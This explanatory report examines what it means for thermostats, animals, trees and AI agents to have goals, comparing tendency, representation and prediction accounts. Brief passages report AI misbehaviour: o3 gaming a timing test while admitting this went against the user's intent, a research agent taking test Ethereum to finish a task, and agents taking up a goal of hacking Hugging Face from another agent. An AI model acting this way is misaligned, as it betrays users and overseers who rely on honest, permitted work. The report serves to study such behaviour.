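# Goal-directedness in artificial agents and in combined human-machine systems

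## What it means to say that a system has a goal

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour is organised around a state of affairs, its goal, that the behaviour tends to bring about or maintain. People constantly ascribe goals to one another, and biologists, engineers and economists ascribe them to animals, control devices and firms. The idea has become practical in artificial intelligence because companies now sell programs that work through long tasks with little supervision, and anyone who wants to know what such a program will do next usually begins by asking what it is trying to achieve.

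A thermostat keeps a living room near 20 °C. A mouse in a maze finds a piece of cheese. A coding agent, meaning a language model that works in steps with tools such as a terminal and a text editor, turns a written request into a program that runs. Each reaches an end and can cope with some disturbance on the way, such as an open window, a blocked passage or a failed test. They have little else in common. The thermostat compares one reading with one setting and has two possible outputs. The mouse can learn the maze, and may leave the cheese alone if it has just eaten. The coding agent has only just received its task and would have worked just as readily on a different one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a single scale of agency, with the human at the top because people choose their goals, revise them and pursue them for years. Levine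 raises, but leaves open, the question of what exactly increases along the scale.

### A working vocabulary

An agent is the thing that acts. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect or that can affect it. The mouse's environment is the maze and the cheese. The thermostat's boundary is less obvious, because the heater can be counted either as part of the agent, along with the sensor and switch, or as part of the environment. Although the choice matters, the hardware does not determine where to draw the boundary.

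A state is a description of the whole situation at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which a mouse starts in the middle of a grid and the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right, so there are two possible starting states. In a longer version, the mouse doesn't know its own position or the cheese's, and can only smell which direction the cheese is in. The smell is an observation, which gives the mouse partial information about the state.

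A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. "Move toward the cheese eight times in ten, and away from it otherwise" is a policy. It describes what the mouse does but not why.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is by some standard. MacDermott and colleagues give +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, so the mouse that gets the cheese eight times in ten has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that chooses at random gets 0, and one that always heads for the cheese gets 1. The mouse need not compute or store any of these numbers. An observer could instead use a function that rewards keeping away from cheese, and the same mouse would then get −0.6. Every policy scores highly on some utility function, so finding one that a system scores highly on is not enough to show that the system has the corresponding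 goal.

Feedback occurs when the effects of a system's output return to it as input and change what it does next. When a room cools below a thermostat's setting, the heater comes on, the room warms, and the heater goes off again. Engineers call this negative feedback because the loop reduces the error, which is the difference between the room's temperature and the setting. In Levine's example, someone wires the same thermostat to an air conditioner, so a falling temperature switches on the cooling and lowers the temperature further. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, which shows that its ability to hold the room at a temperature depended on the mechanisms around it.

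### The designer's goal, the user's goal and the system's goal

"The goal of the system" can mean what its designers had in mind, what a user asks it for, or the state its behaviour actually tends towards. With a thermostat, these usually agree closely enough that nobody notices the difference. The manufacturer wants a device that holds whatever temperature the household chooses, the household chooses 20 °C, and the device holds it. But if the sensor is fixed above a radiator, the device will keep the sensor at 20 °C while the far end of the room stays cold.

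Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced a gap of this kind. They trained a neural network to steer a cartoon mouse through computer-generated mazes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to earn more of it. The reward came from reaching the cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random, the mouse went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese. They call the cheese the intended objective and the corner the behavioural objective.

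The case is relevant to goals because the mouse had kept its skill. A mouse that gets stuck behind a wall may simply be bad at mazes, whereas one that finds its way through an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner is good at something, though not at what its trainers wanted.

Identifying a system's goal takes guesswork. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It might have learned to go right or to go to the tall wall there, and the researchers needed further tests to favour the first explanation. A system may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a maze network from the same work and reports that in some mazes it went to the corner where the cheese had been during training, and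 in others to the cheese itself. People can also describe the same goal more or less specifically. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, now or later, or merely wants not to be hungry. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective.

These mazes have no user. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which all three goals differ. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast version of a small numerical program.

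- The designer's goal, broadly, was an assistant that does what developers and users intend.
- The user's goal was the fast program.
- The system's behaviour centred on the timing score. It exploited the test set-up, so that its program appeared to run almost infinitely fast without doing the work.

The designer's goal and the user's goal are compatible here, since an assistant that followed the testers' intentions would have written the fast program. The goal suggested by the system's actual behaviour is compatible with neither of them.

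A misunderstanding does not seem to explain the behaviour. When METR asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, the model answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem in the intended way, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. The behaviour was far from universal, though. An earlier version of o3 showed it in 0.7 per cent of runs on one of METR's task collections, and in every run of one task in another collection. Calling "the score" the model's goal also needs some care, because METR's tests did not reward the model for scoring well. METR takes the behaviour as evidence of what the model learned to do in training, where high scores were rewarded.

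*An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* (Dent, October 2026) describes a related, more recent case, in which an agent took test tokens of the cryptocurrency Ethereum to complete its work. The agent's goal was to finish the task, and the problem was the means it used.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification, which is defining the desired behaviour, from validation, which is checking that the definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. A designer can fail at either. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a taxonomy of how AI systems handle requests, points out that a system usually also has to decide details the user left open. Either the user or the system alone may determine what the system takes the request to be, or both may contribute, as when a user picks among the system's suggestions.

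*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) offers one explanation of why an artefact's behaviour would centre on something nobody chose. An artefact has no inner principle that confines it to its maker's purpose, and a complex artefact serves several imposed ends at once. If training rewards long-range planning and the system is used where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary to its success even though no designer specified this.

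### Six examples

Six systems make useful test cases because they differ in whether anyone designed them, whether anyone uses them, and how they achieve their ends.

| Example | What it reaches or keeps | Designer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Rest at the lowest point | None | None |
| Thermostat | A temperature at its sensor | Manufacturer | Whoever turns the dial |
| Tree | Its full-grown form | None | None |
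| Mouse in a maze | The cheese, or a corner | None for the animal; researchers for the trained network | None |
| Language-model agent | A finished task, or a high score | The company that trained it | Whoever writes the request |
| Engineer working with a coding agent | A working program | A company for the agent, nobody for the pair | The engineer, who is also part of the pair |

A ball at the bottom of a slope is a hard case at the low end of the scale of goal-directedness. If it is pushed partway up, it rolls back, yet few people would say it wants to be at the bottom. A tree is harder to dismiss. It keeps growing upward after losing a branch, and no single part of it seems to control the direction of growth.

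The language-model agent can do the same task as the mouse, which makes the two easier to compare. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move one square at a time to a goal square. The whole grid was visible to the model, so the researchers could compute the best move at every step and compare the agent's choice with it. They could also look inside the network for traces of the goal's location, which is harder to do with a mouse.

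*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) documents how an engineer used coding agents to rewrite Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript, in another programming language. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner, who works at Anthropic and used its model Claude, finished in 11 days by running about 50 automated workflows, and estimated that a small team would have needed a full year. In each workflow, some copies of the model wrote code, others looked for faults in it, and the corrections were fed back. Bun's existing tests, with about a million individual checks, gave the effort a fixed target.

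Sumner, the engineer, wrote little of the code but read the output and changed the workflows when something went wrong. About two minutes into the main run, for instance, the agents began issuing version-control commands that disrupted one another's work, and Sumner had the workflow forbid those commands. There were therefore two feedback loops, one correcting the code and another correcting the process that produced it, and Sumner was part of the second. The commit history is not enough to determine whether Sumner and the agents made up a joint system with one goal, or whether Sumner was a person with a goal using an elaborate tool.

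### Three accounts and what depends on them

The literature contains three competing accounts of what it means for a system to have a goal. On the tendency account, a system has a goal if it moves toward the same small set of states from many starting points and despite disturbances. On the representation account, the system must contain something that stands for the goal and use it to choose what to do. On the prediction account, which descends from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming it has that goal helps to predict its behaviour.

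The three criteria often give the same result in everyday cases, and a hungry mouse probably meets all of them. They give different results for the ball and the tree, and this difference has practical consequences.

Saying that a system has a goal can help predict what it will do in new situations. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first works out the best move from the rules, while the second looks it up in a giant table. They play identically, so someone who had watched only ordinary games could not tell them apart. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second plays terribly. Assuming that each program is trying to win would correctly predict only the first one's play in the reversed game. People are interested in an AI system's goals mostly because of situations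 like this, where there is no record of past behaviour.

Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to predict its behaviour. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone has a harmless goal, but if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. A prediction also requires an estimate of how the agent represents its surroundings, and Levine notes that many combinations of goal and representation are compatible with the same behaviour.

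In safety work, the choice of account determines what researchers examine. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than an incompetent one, since it can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. A tester who holds the tendency account will disturb the system and observe where it ends up. Arghal and colleagues think observing behavior is not enough, because a system with misaligned internal goals could behave well for as long as that was useful to it, so they also examine internal states.

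Some tests of purposefulness depend on a particular definition of a goal. FIT-Eval, a test protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys, scores how purposeful AI systems are. Its lowest level reads "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." Under that wording, a program that reliably returned to some end without representing it would be hard to score above the lowest level. The protocol's levels serve as thresholds for managing risk, so the wording affects how much oversight a system gets.

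Whether a system has a goal also bears on who is responsible for what it does. Levine considers an old objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. Levine thinks this is right for calculators and compilers but fits AI agents less well. Levine's example is a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site after getting it from another AI agent, not from a human. Anyone who holds that only operators have goals must trace this one back to people who may never have had it. Granting that the agents had a goal of their own still leaves open which people are responsible for the damage, since it does not by itself excuse whoever built the agents or set them running.

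## Tending toward a target state without representing it

The tendency account grew out of weapons research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short essay that became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

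In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow set aside the internal workings of animals and machines and looked only at how outside events changed them and how they changed their surroundings. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to some final condition, such as contact with another object. They conceded that "may be interpreted" was vague, so they gave examples. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its hands are not moving toward any final position. A gun can serve a purpose, but its owner can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because its own mechanism directs it to the target.

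Like the thermostat, the torpedo works by negative feedback. It steers to reduce the error, which is the gap between it and its target. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological", traditionally used for explanations that appeal to purposes, for behaviour controlled in this way. Teleology had been discredited because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. The torpedo's behaviour avoids this problem because the present error causes the turn, whether or not the torpedo later hits its target.

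Feedback can also make errors grow. Suppose a machine built to follow a moving light turns too far. It then receives a stronger signal to turn back, overshoots by more on the other side, and swings in widening arcs until it misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The machine and the patients still seem to have the goal they keep missing, which has been hard to explain on later versions of the account.

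### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers who developed the account, notably Ernest Nagel, wanted a criterion for goal-directedness that would apply to a missile, a kidney and a falcon without mentioning purposes. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines the two features they settled on.

- **Plasticity:** the system reaches the outcome from different starting positions, or by different causal routes.
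- **Persistence:** when disturbances within a certain range occur, inside or outside the system, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome. A disturbance here is something that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

A falcon shows plasticity when it finds prey from any corner of a field, and persistence when it changes its flight as the prey moves. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a physiological example. Mammals' blood stays at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water from it and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the concentration is back near 90 per cent. We can explain this without supposing that the kidneys represent the target concentration.

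These definitions mention only causes and effects, so a system's origin doesn't affect whether it is goal-directed. Tugby notes that on this view a machine that came about by accident could be goal-directed, and a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people whatever its designer wanted.

Plasticity and persistence both have counterparts in the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. An attractor is a set of states that such a system approaches from the states around it and then does not leave. The states from which the system approaches an attractor form its basin of attraction. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, proposes that a goal is an attractor of a certain kind. Plasticity means that the system reaches the attractor from any starting state in the basin, and persistence means that it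 still does so after a perturbation moves it to another state in the basin.

### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint reaches nearly the same idea from computer science, where optimizing means searching for the value that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps tending toward those target states despite perturbations. The system includes everything involved, both the thing that changes and whatever is changing it.

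Flint compares optimizing systems on three measures.

- **Robustness** is the number of ways in which someone can disturb the system, and how severely, without ending its tendency toward the target states. A self-driving car may cope with being on a different part of the road but not with altered memory in its computer.
- **Duality** is the extent to which an observer can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it works on. A robot and the vase it carries separate easily.
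- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system different target states while leaving it an optimizing system. In the robot's case, changing a few memory cells could send the vase to another shelf.

The definition gives these results for six simple systems.

| System | Starting states | Target states | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Ball anywhere in the valley | Ball at the bottom | Yes, weakly |
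| Ball in a valley with a robot that wants it at the bottom | The same | The same | Yes, more robustly |
| Tree in a sealed plot | Any with a living tree or seed | Any full-grown form of the tree | Yes |
| Satellite | In orbit | None: after a push it stays in a new orbit | No |
| Billiard table | Balls in motion | None: moving one ball changes where they all stop | No |
| Capped bottle of water | Water inside | Water inside | No |

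The ball still reaches the lowest point if its position or speed changes, but a barrier stops it, and it would not roll at all if it were a cube. A capable robot can lift the ball over the barrier, but it also makes the system fragile in new ways. Cutting a wire can disable the robot, and flipping one sign in its code can make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint suggests that this second kind of change, called retargeting, points toward what people mean by an agent.

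By contrast, the tree can sprout a new trunk even if someone fells it at the base. Damage may change which full-grown shape it reaches, but all such shapes are in the target set. The tree has no separate part that optimizes the rest. DNA is not such a part, because every cell has its own copy, altering a few copies hardly affects growth, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell. Without one, the tree is also hard to retarget, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing all its cells at once.

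Flint counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, a term the essay uses for things like a robot with the goal of moving a ball. Flint therefore uses "goal-directed" more narrowly than the tendency account does. In this report's terms, the tree has an implicit goal, meaning that it robustly reaches a target state even though nothing inside it needs to represent that state.

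Daniel Filan, another writer on AI safety, had used the bottle cap to test earlier definitions, some of which classified it as an optimizer because it confines water to a small region. The cap does not meet Flint's definition, because the starting states and the target states are the same set and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. Flint also rejects the satellite, which fits the definition better than Flint's later mention of a satellite in orbit as an example of a stable cycle, since that would make the orbit a target set.

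All these systems eventually run out of usable energy. A sealed plot containing a tree, for example, would end as a uniform gas. To handle this, Flint suggests assuming an outside power source or considering the system's tendency only up to some fixed time.

### The square-root program

The definition is easiest to test on a short program in Flint's essay that finds the square root of two by looking for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The program starts from a guess, computes the slope of this function, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times the slope from the guess. If the guess is 1, the slope is −4 and the next guess is 1.004. The guesses rise slowly to 1.414, where the slope is almost zero and the program stops.

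Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a value while they were running. If someone changes this program's current guess to 3, the slope is 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program eventually returns to 1.414. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, and takes the basin of attraction to include every value the computer can store for it, but the actual basin is narrower.

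| Guess after overwriting | Next guess | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.916 | 1.414 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −1.414 |
| 20 | −11.84 | −1.414 |
| 0 | None | Stops immediately at 0 |
| 30 | −77.76 | Diverges |

Each step multiplies the guess x by 1.008 − 0.004x². When x is more than about 22.4 from zero, that factor is below −1, so each new guess has the opposite sign and is farther from zero than the last. From 30 the program goes to −77.76, then to about 1,802, and within ten steps the numbers are too large for the computer to handle. Starting at zero fails because the program stops where the slope is exactly zero.

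This doesn't refute the definition, because Flint says that every basin has an edge. A smaller step would push this one outward. But the example shows how easy it is to misjudge a basin, even with the complete code in view. The result −1.414 is the function's other minimum, so it counts as a failure only if the target is the positive square root rather than either minimum.

John Wentworth raised a different objection in the comments under the essay. A program could solve the same kind of problem in one pass, by working out algebraically where the slope is zero. Such a program seems to be optimizing, but it makes no series of guesses that someone could disturb. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice, and that even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers find by repeated approximation. Wentworth answered that the repetition then happens inside a sub-problem,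 whose target may differ from that of the whole problem. That seems right, so finding convergence somewhere inside a program does not reveal what the whole program is for.

### The equilibrium objection

A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from any side and returns there after a push, so it is both plastic and persistent. If that gives the marble a goal, then almost everything that settles into a stable state has one too. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem and thinks it defeats any account that relies on a system's dynamics alone. Nagel also thought that a concept covering nearly every process would be superfluous.

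One reply is to count the ball as an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, a statement of research problems in agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), accepts that systems with attractors are optimizers, if boring ones, and describes agents as the more interesting class. Flint's measures make this easier to accept, because the ball and the ball with a robot still differ greatly in robustness, even if calling something an optimizing system may tell us very little.

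Bedau also argues that if every system that tends toward a state counts as goal-directed, a faulty system will be assigned the wrong goal. A thermostat whose switch has stuck on will drive the room toward some stifling temperature and hold it there. On the tendency account, that temperature is now its target state. This is enough to predict what the device will do next, but to say that the device is broken, we also need the designer's or the user's goal.

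Nagel instead tried to exclude the marble by adding a condition, usually called orthogonality, that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls this requirement somewhat obscure and says it was meant to rule out results of simple physical law. Bedau tests several versions of it on pendulums, which return to rest like the marble and which he assumes have no goals.

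- If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length independently of gravity.
- If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies.
- If those forces must also be coordinated, the magnetic pendulum drops out, but so does the blood system, in which the kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood.
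- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, most genuine cases drop out, because a persistent system works by matching one to the other.
- If the system may produce that match itself through its own structure, the marble is back in, since shattering the bowl destroys the match.

Adding complexity does not help either. Bedau imagines a contraption with pendulums hung from one another, an electromagnet powered by a waterfall, and a temperature control linked to the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal path from disturbance to recovery is now very indirect, but the contraption still seems to have no goal.

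This is a strong case against the conditions Bedau considers, but it assumes we can tell which systems really have goals. Okasha points out that participants in the older debate generally took such judgements for granted and used them as data. He doubts that this was justified, partly because "goal-directed" is not a technical term in biology.

### Doing work to hold a state

Cyberneticians have another way to exclude the ball. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* grants that a goal resembles a stable equilibrium, since different starting states lead to the same end in both cases. But a stable system returns without effort, whereas a goal-directed system has to intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be its equilibrium. The ball stays at the bottom without intervention, so it does not qualify. A thermostat counts as goal-directed because a heated room in winter would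 cool to the outside temperature if the heater stopped. A living tree also counts, because it dries out and decays when it can no longer take in energy.

Heylighen builds a similar restriction into the dynamical account by requiring the attractor to be far from equilibrium, meaning that a continuing flow of energy or matter sustains it. This gives the intuitive answer for the shared examples but works less well elsewhere. The whirlpool above a bath drain exists only while water flows through it, and it can re-form after a gentle stir. Bedau mentions the whirlpool as something with no interests of its own, and few people would say it has a goal. A powered electromagnet holding a pendulum to one side also acts to keep the pendulum out of equilibrium.

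The restriction also seems to exclude some systems with richer behaviour. In *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026) studied Lenia, a simulated grid in which each cell has a value from 0 to 1 that changes according to the cells around it. Some patterns hold together as they move across the grid. The researchers created regions from which no information could reach a pattern. They then released four kinds of pattern in ten environments containing such regions, facing each of 360 directions, and ran them for 2,000 steps.

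Contact with these regions could destroy a pattern. Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from them or travel along their edges, while the fourth usually died on meeting them. The rules included no instruction to avoid anything, and Cool and colleagues found no explicit representation of danger. They then blocked a small patch at each point of a pattern's body in turn. The pattern changed direction by a large amount only when it took a long and badly distorted path back to its normal shape. The places where blocking caused these large turns lay next to places where it was fatal.

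The researchers' explanation is that the shape is an attractor and the direction of travel is not. A pattern pushed close to the edge of its basin recovers its shape but may come out facing another way. In three of the four kinds of pattern, the new direction tended to lead away from the disturbance, though the researchers stress that this "could have been otherwise". This is good evidence that something resembling avoidance can arise without representation. It does not show that the patterns want to survive, and the researchers tested only one type of disturbance on four kinds of pattern. Lenia has no quantity analogous to energy, so the patterns do not meet Heylighen's condition. Cool and colleagues instead propose grading systems by the complexity of their attractors, which would put the ball at the bottom of the same scale as the patterns.

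### Whether a goal must be good for something

Bedau thinks the marble has no goal because its coming to rest has no value for anyone. If an animal had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, or a surveyor set them on a table to see how steady the table was, the marble would move exactly as before. But its coming to rest would be good for the animal or the surveyor, and the marble would be part of a goal-directed system made up of the device and its user. Being part of a larger system is not enough, because a marble and bowl in a lifeless solar system would still have no goal.

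Bedau uses "good for" to mean that a behaviour serves or partly makes up the beneficiary's own interests, which do not depend on how much anybody else values the beneficiary. Water is good for a plant even though the plant has no attitude toward water. Human interest in an outcome is not enough to make it a goal. A marble does not gain a goal because a person cares where it stops, and animals that nobody has discovered still pursue goals.

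Other writers locate the value in a system's own survival. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* describes goals as temporary attractors in an organism's activity, and traces the norms that make error possible to the organism's need to maintain itself. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise describes goal-directedness as a tendency to maintain or restore the conditions a system needs to continue, and contrasts this with a machine whose goal somebody else assigned. By that standard the tree, unlike the thermostat, has a goal of its own.

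Value explains why some outcomes count as errors, which a system's dynamics cannot do, but it is less useful for predicting behaviour. In Bedau's own example, the marble moves the same way whether or not anyone benefits, so knowing that the behaviour is good for someone adds nothing to a forecast of where the marble will go. The trained maze network that ran to an empty corner is also awkward for the value theory. Running there served no interest of the network's and was not what its trainers had intended, yet the corner was the best guide to where it would go next.

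### Goals never reached

A criterion based on success does not easily account for goal-directed behavior that fails. The light-following machine whose swings keep widening never reaches its light, and a cat may wait all day at an empty mousehole. Tugby, drawing on the philosopher Israel Scheffler, notes that the cat's crouching fits several goals equally well, such as catching a mouse or catching a bird.

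A natural reply is that the cat would have chased and caught a mouse if one had come out. Flint's definition already includes this kind of hypothetical test, because the basin contains states the system never visits. But Tugby gives examples in which the test gives the wrong result.

- The cat's owner would have offered it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would then have ignored the mouse, although it was waiting for one.
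- A bird of prey regularly wounds its victims without killing them, so its behaviour converges on wounding when its goal is to kill.
- The cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream, although that is not why it was crouching there.

Adding "unless something interferes" helps only if we can say what counts as interference. A complete list would never end, and defining interference as whatever stops the cat from succeeding makes the claim trivially true. Tugby takes seriously the possibility that goal-directedness is a real property that explains such hypothetical facts and does not reduce to them. Progress is easier with programs, because a researcher can rerun them from a state they would not otherwise have entered. Overwriting the guess with 30 is such a test, and its result is not in doubt.

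The philosopher Michael Trestman accepts that the tendency account cannot cover every goal, and he applies it only to implicit goal-directedness. He defines this purely by a system's causal dynamics, as a particular way of converging robustly on an outcome, whereas explicit goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal. A single peck at a grain does not reveal which outcome a chicken's behaviour converges on, since a mechanical chicken that always pecks in the same spot might be just as accurate once. Moving the grain distinguishes the two, because only the real chicken's pecks would follow it.

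Trestman also distinguishes both kinds of goal from evolutionary function, which is the effect that led natural selection to favour a trait. Freshwater plankton illustrate the difference between a function and an implicit goal. They move up and down through the day in response to light, but Okasha explains that selection probably favoured this movement for a benefit that correlates with light levels, such as avoiding predators.

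Trestman concedes that a goal ruled out by the laws of nature probably requires a representation. An inventor working on a perpetual-motion machine is not in the basin of attraction of any state in which the machine runs, because no such state exists. Something else has to make a running machine the inventor's goal, and an inner representation is the obvious candidate. This concession is reasonable, and the tendency account still applies to thermostats, trees and much of animal behaviour.

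### The choice of variables

The remaining objection is that whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on how someone describes it. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that the same physical system may or may not show goal-directed behaviour, depending on what the observer defines as the agent. A reader at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory made the related criticism that Flint's essay gives no rule for choosing the size of the basin or the target set. For example, the satellite does not tend to return to its old orbit. But if the target is wreckage on the ground, a satellite in a low enough orbit tends toward it from many starting positions, because air resistance keeps slowing it down.

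In Lenia, Cool and colleagues judged whether a pattern had recovered using a measure of shape that ignores position and direction. By that measure, a surviving pattern returns to its original shape. If they had included the direction of travel, many of the same recoveries would have counted as permanent changes.

Disturbing the system limits this freedom. *Defining optimization* considers the trivial claim that a system was optimizing for whatever exact outcome it produced. That claim fails for the billiard balls, because moving one ball during the run leads to a different final arrangement. Once an observer has chosen the variables, the starting states and the disturbances, whether the system returns to the target is a matter of fact. Flint's advice to describe the complete physical system, not just the part that changes, is also useful. In the square-root case, that means including the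 computer as well as the number in its memory.

Perturbation tests can establish that a system has a tendency, but they do not pick out one of its tendencies as its goal, so several descriptions can still pass. The satellite does tend toward the ground, and the thermostat above a radiator does hold its sensor at 20 °C, whether or not anyone cares about the temperature of that patch of wall.

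## Whether a goal must be represented inside the system

An inventor can want to build a working perpetual-motion machine, but no physical system can tend toward one. The inventor must therefore have that goal in some other way, presumably as an idea. According to the representation account, every goal is represented inside the system in this way. Defenders of the account usually argue from causation.

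1. Goal-directed behaviour happens because of its goal.
2. The goal lies in the future and may never come about, and a future state cannot cause present behaviour.
3. So a present state must cause the behaviour, and this state must represent the goal.

The argument applies to a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up, a case Okasha uses against purely behavioural definitions of goal-directedness. The stream no longer exists, so it cannot be causing the fish to swim there, but some trace of it inside the fish could be.

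Okasha also thinks that persistence and plasticity describe people rather badly. People drop projects halfway or give up after one failure, and nobody concludes that they had no goal while they were trying. Their actions seem to count as goal-directed because they had the goal in mind. Okasha doesn't require this representation to be conscious, since cognitive scientists routinely posit representations that a person is unaware of. He is cautious about extending the idea to a tadpole turning into a frog, because the tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult, which is more controversial than saying that a brain represents the world.

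### Whether goals explain behaviour

At least one researcher, David McFarland, has firmly opposed the first premise. In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), three scientists and three philosophers debate goal-directed and intentional behaviour. McFarland, who studied animal behaviour, doubted that a science of it needed either concept. According to Okasha, McFarland also held that even human behaviour is not really goal-directed, and that natural selection has programmed people to believe otherwise.

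Okasha suggests that McFarland took this position because he did not believe in mental representation, since he saw no way to reconcile beliefs and desires with neuroscience. If so, McFarland accepted the representation account of what a goal requires and concluded that there are no goals. Someone who holds the tendency account could accept everything McFarland thought about brains and still count the salmon as goal-directed.

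The philosopher Alan Montefiore replied that we need these concepts to explain how language can be meaningful. This defends human goals but gives little support for the salmon having goals. The physiologist Denis Noble argued that intentions do not cause neural events, although intentionality is responsible for our actions. If Noble is right, the argument from causation faces a problem even for people, because it depends on the representation being a cause.

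Okasha himself thinks that if representations cause much human behaviour, they probably cause some animal behaviour too, because humans and other animals are related by evolution and have similar nervous systems. But he also finds that biologists use the language of goals in three ways.

- In the mid-twentieth-century debate about purpose in nature, it covered any process that reliably reaches an endpoint, including an embryo's development and an insect's flight toward light.
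- Researchers on animal cognition reserve it for behaviour that comes from a mental representation of the goal. For them, the insect is a standard example of behaviour that is *not* goal-directed.
- Evolutionary biologists often write as if an organism were an agent trying to reproduce. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead.

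The honeybee explanation is a problem for the argument from causation. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want such a thing, yet the explanation is informative. It explains the behaviour by past natural selection, which favoured bees that behaved this way, so it doesn't require a future cause or a present representation of the goal.

He defends this third use only if the organism's traits serve a single overall end. An ant infected with the liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite must enter a sheep to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treated the infected ant as one agent with one goal would misunderstand its behavior.

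The claim that a goal explains a system's behaviour can be true in several senses, but only the sense used in research on animal cognition requires, by definition, that the system represent the goal.

### Present causes of other kinds

The second premise is hard to dispute, but the step from a present cause to a representation is weak. Rosenblueth and colleagues' torpedo turns because of its present error, which is one candidate for a present cause that does not represent the goal. Other writers have proposed further candidates.

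The biologist Ernst Mayr thought that an evolved program, written mainly in the genes, guides each goal-directed process. The program exists before the process begins, so no cause has to act backwards in time. Nagel objected that nobody observes such a program, so our judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha answers that this objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. He rejects Mayr's view instead because genes respond so much to their surroundings that they hardly resemble a fixed set of instructions.

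Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, and a cat could similarly be directed toward catching a mouse even if no mouse ever comes. The cat has the disposition now, but the disposition need not represent anything. The temporary attractors that Barandiaran and Rama identify with goals are also features of an organism's current activity.

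Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* hunt by making long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way. They seem to study the terrain before setting off, which makes the detours look planned. Okasha reports experiments in which the spider followed a rule of thumb, choosing its direction at each moment by whether there were horizontal lines in its field of vision. These experiments count against a planned route but leave open whether the spider keeps some trace of the prey itself.

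The argument from causation therefore doesn't show that every goal-directed system must represent its goal. Every such system needs a present cause for what it does, but whether that cause is a representation has to be worked out for each system.

### What the inner state has to be

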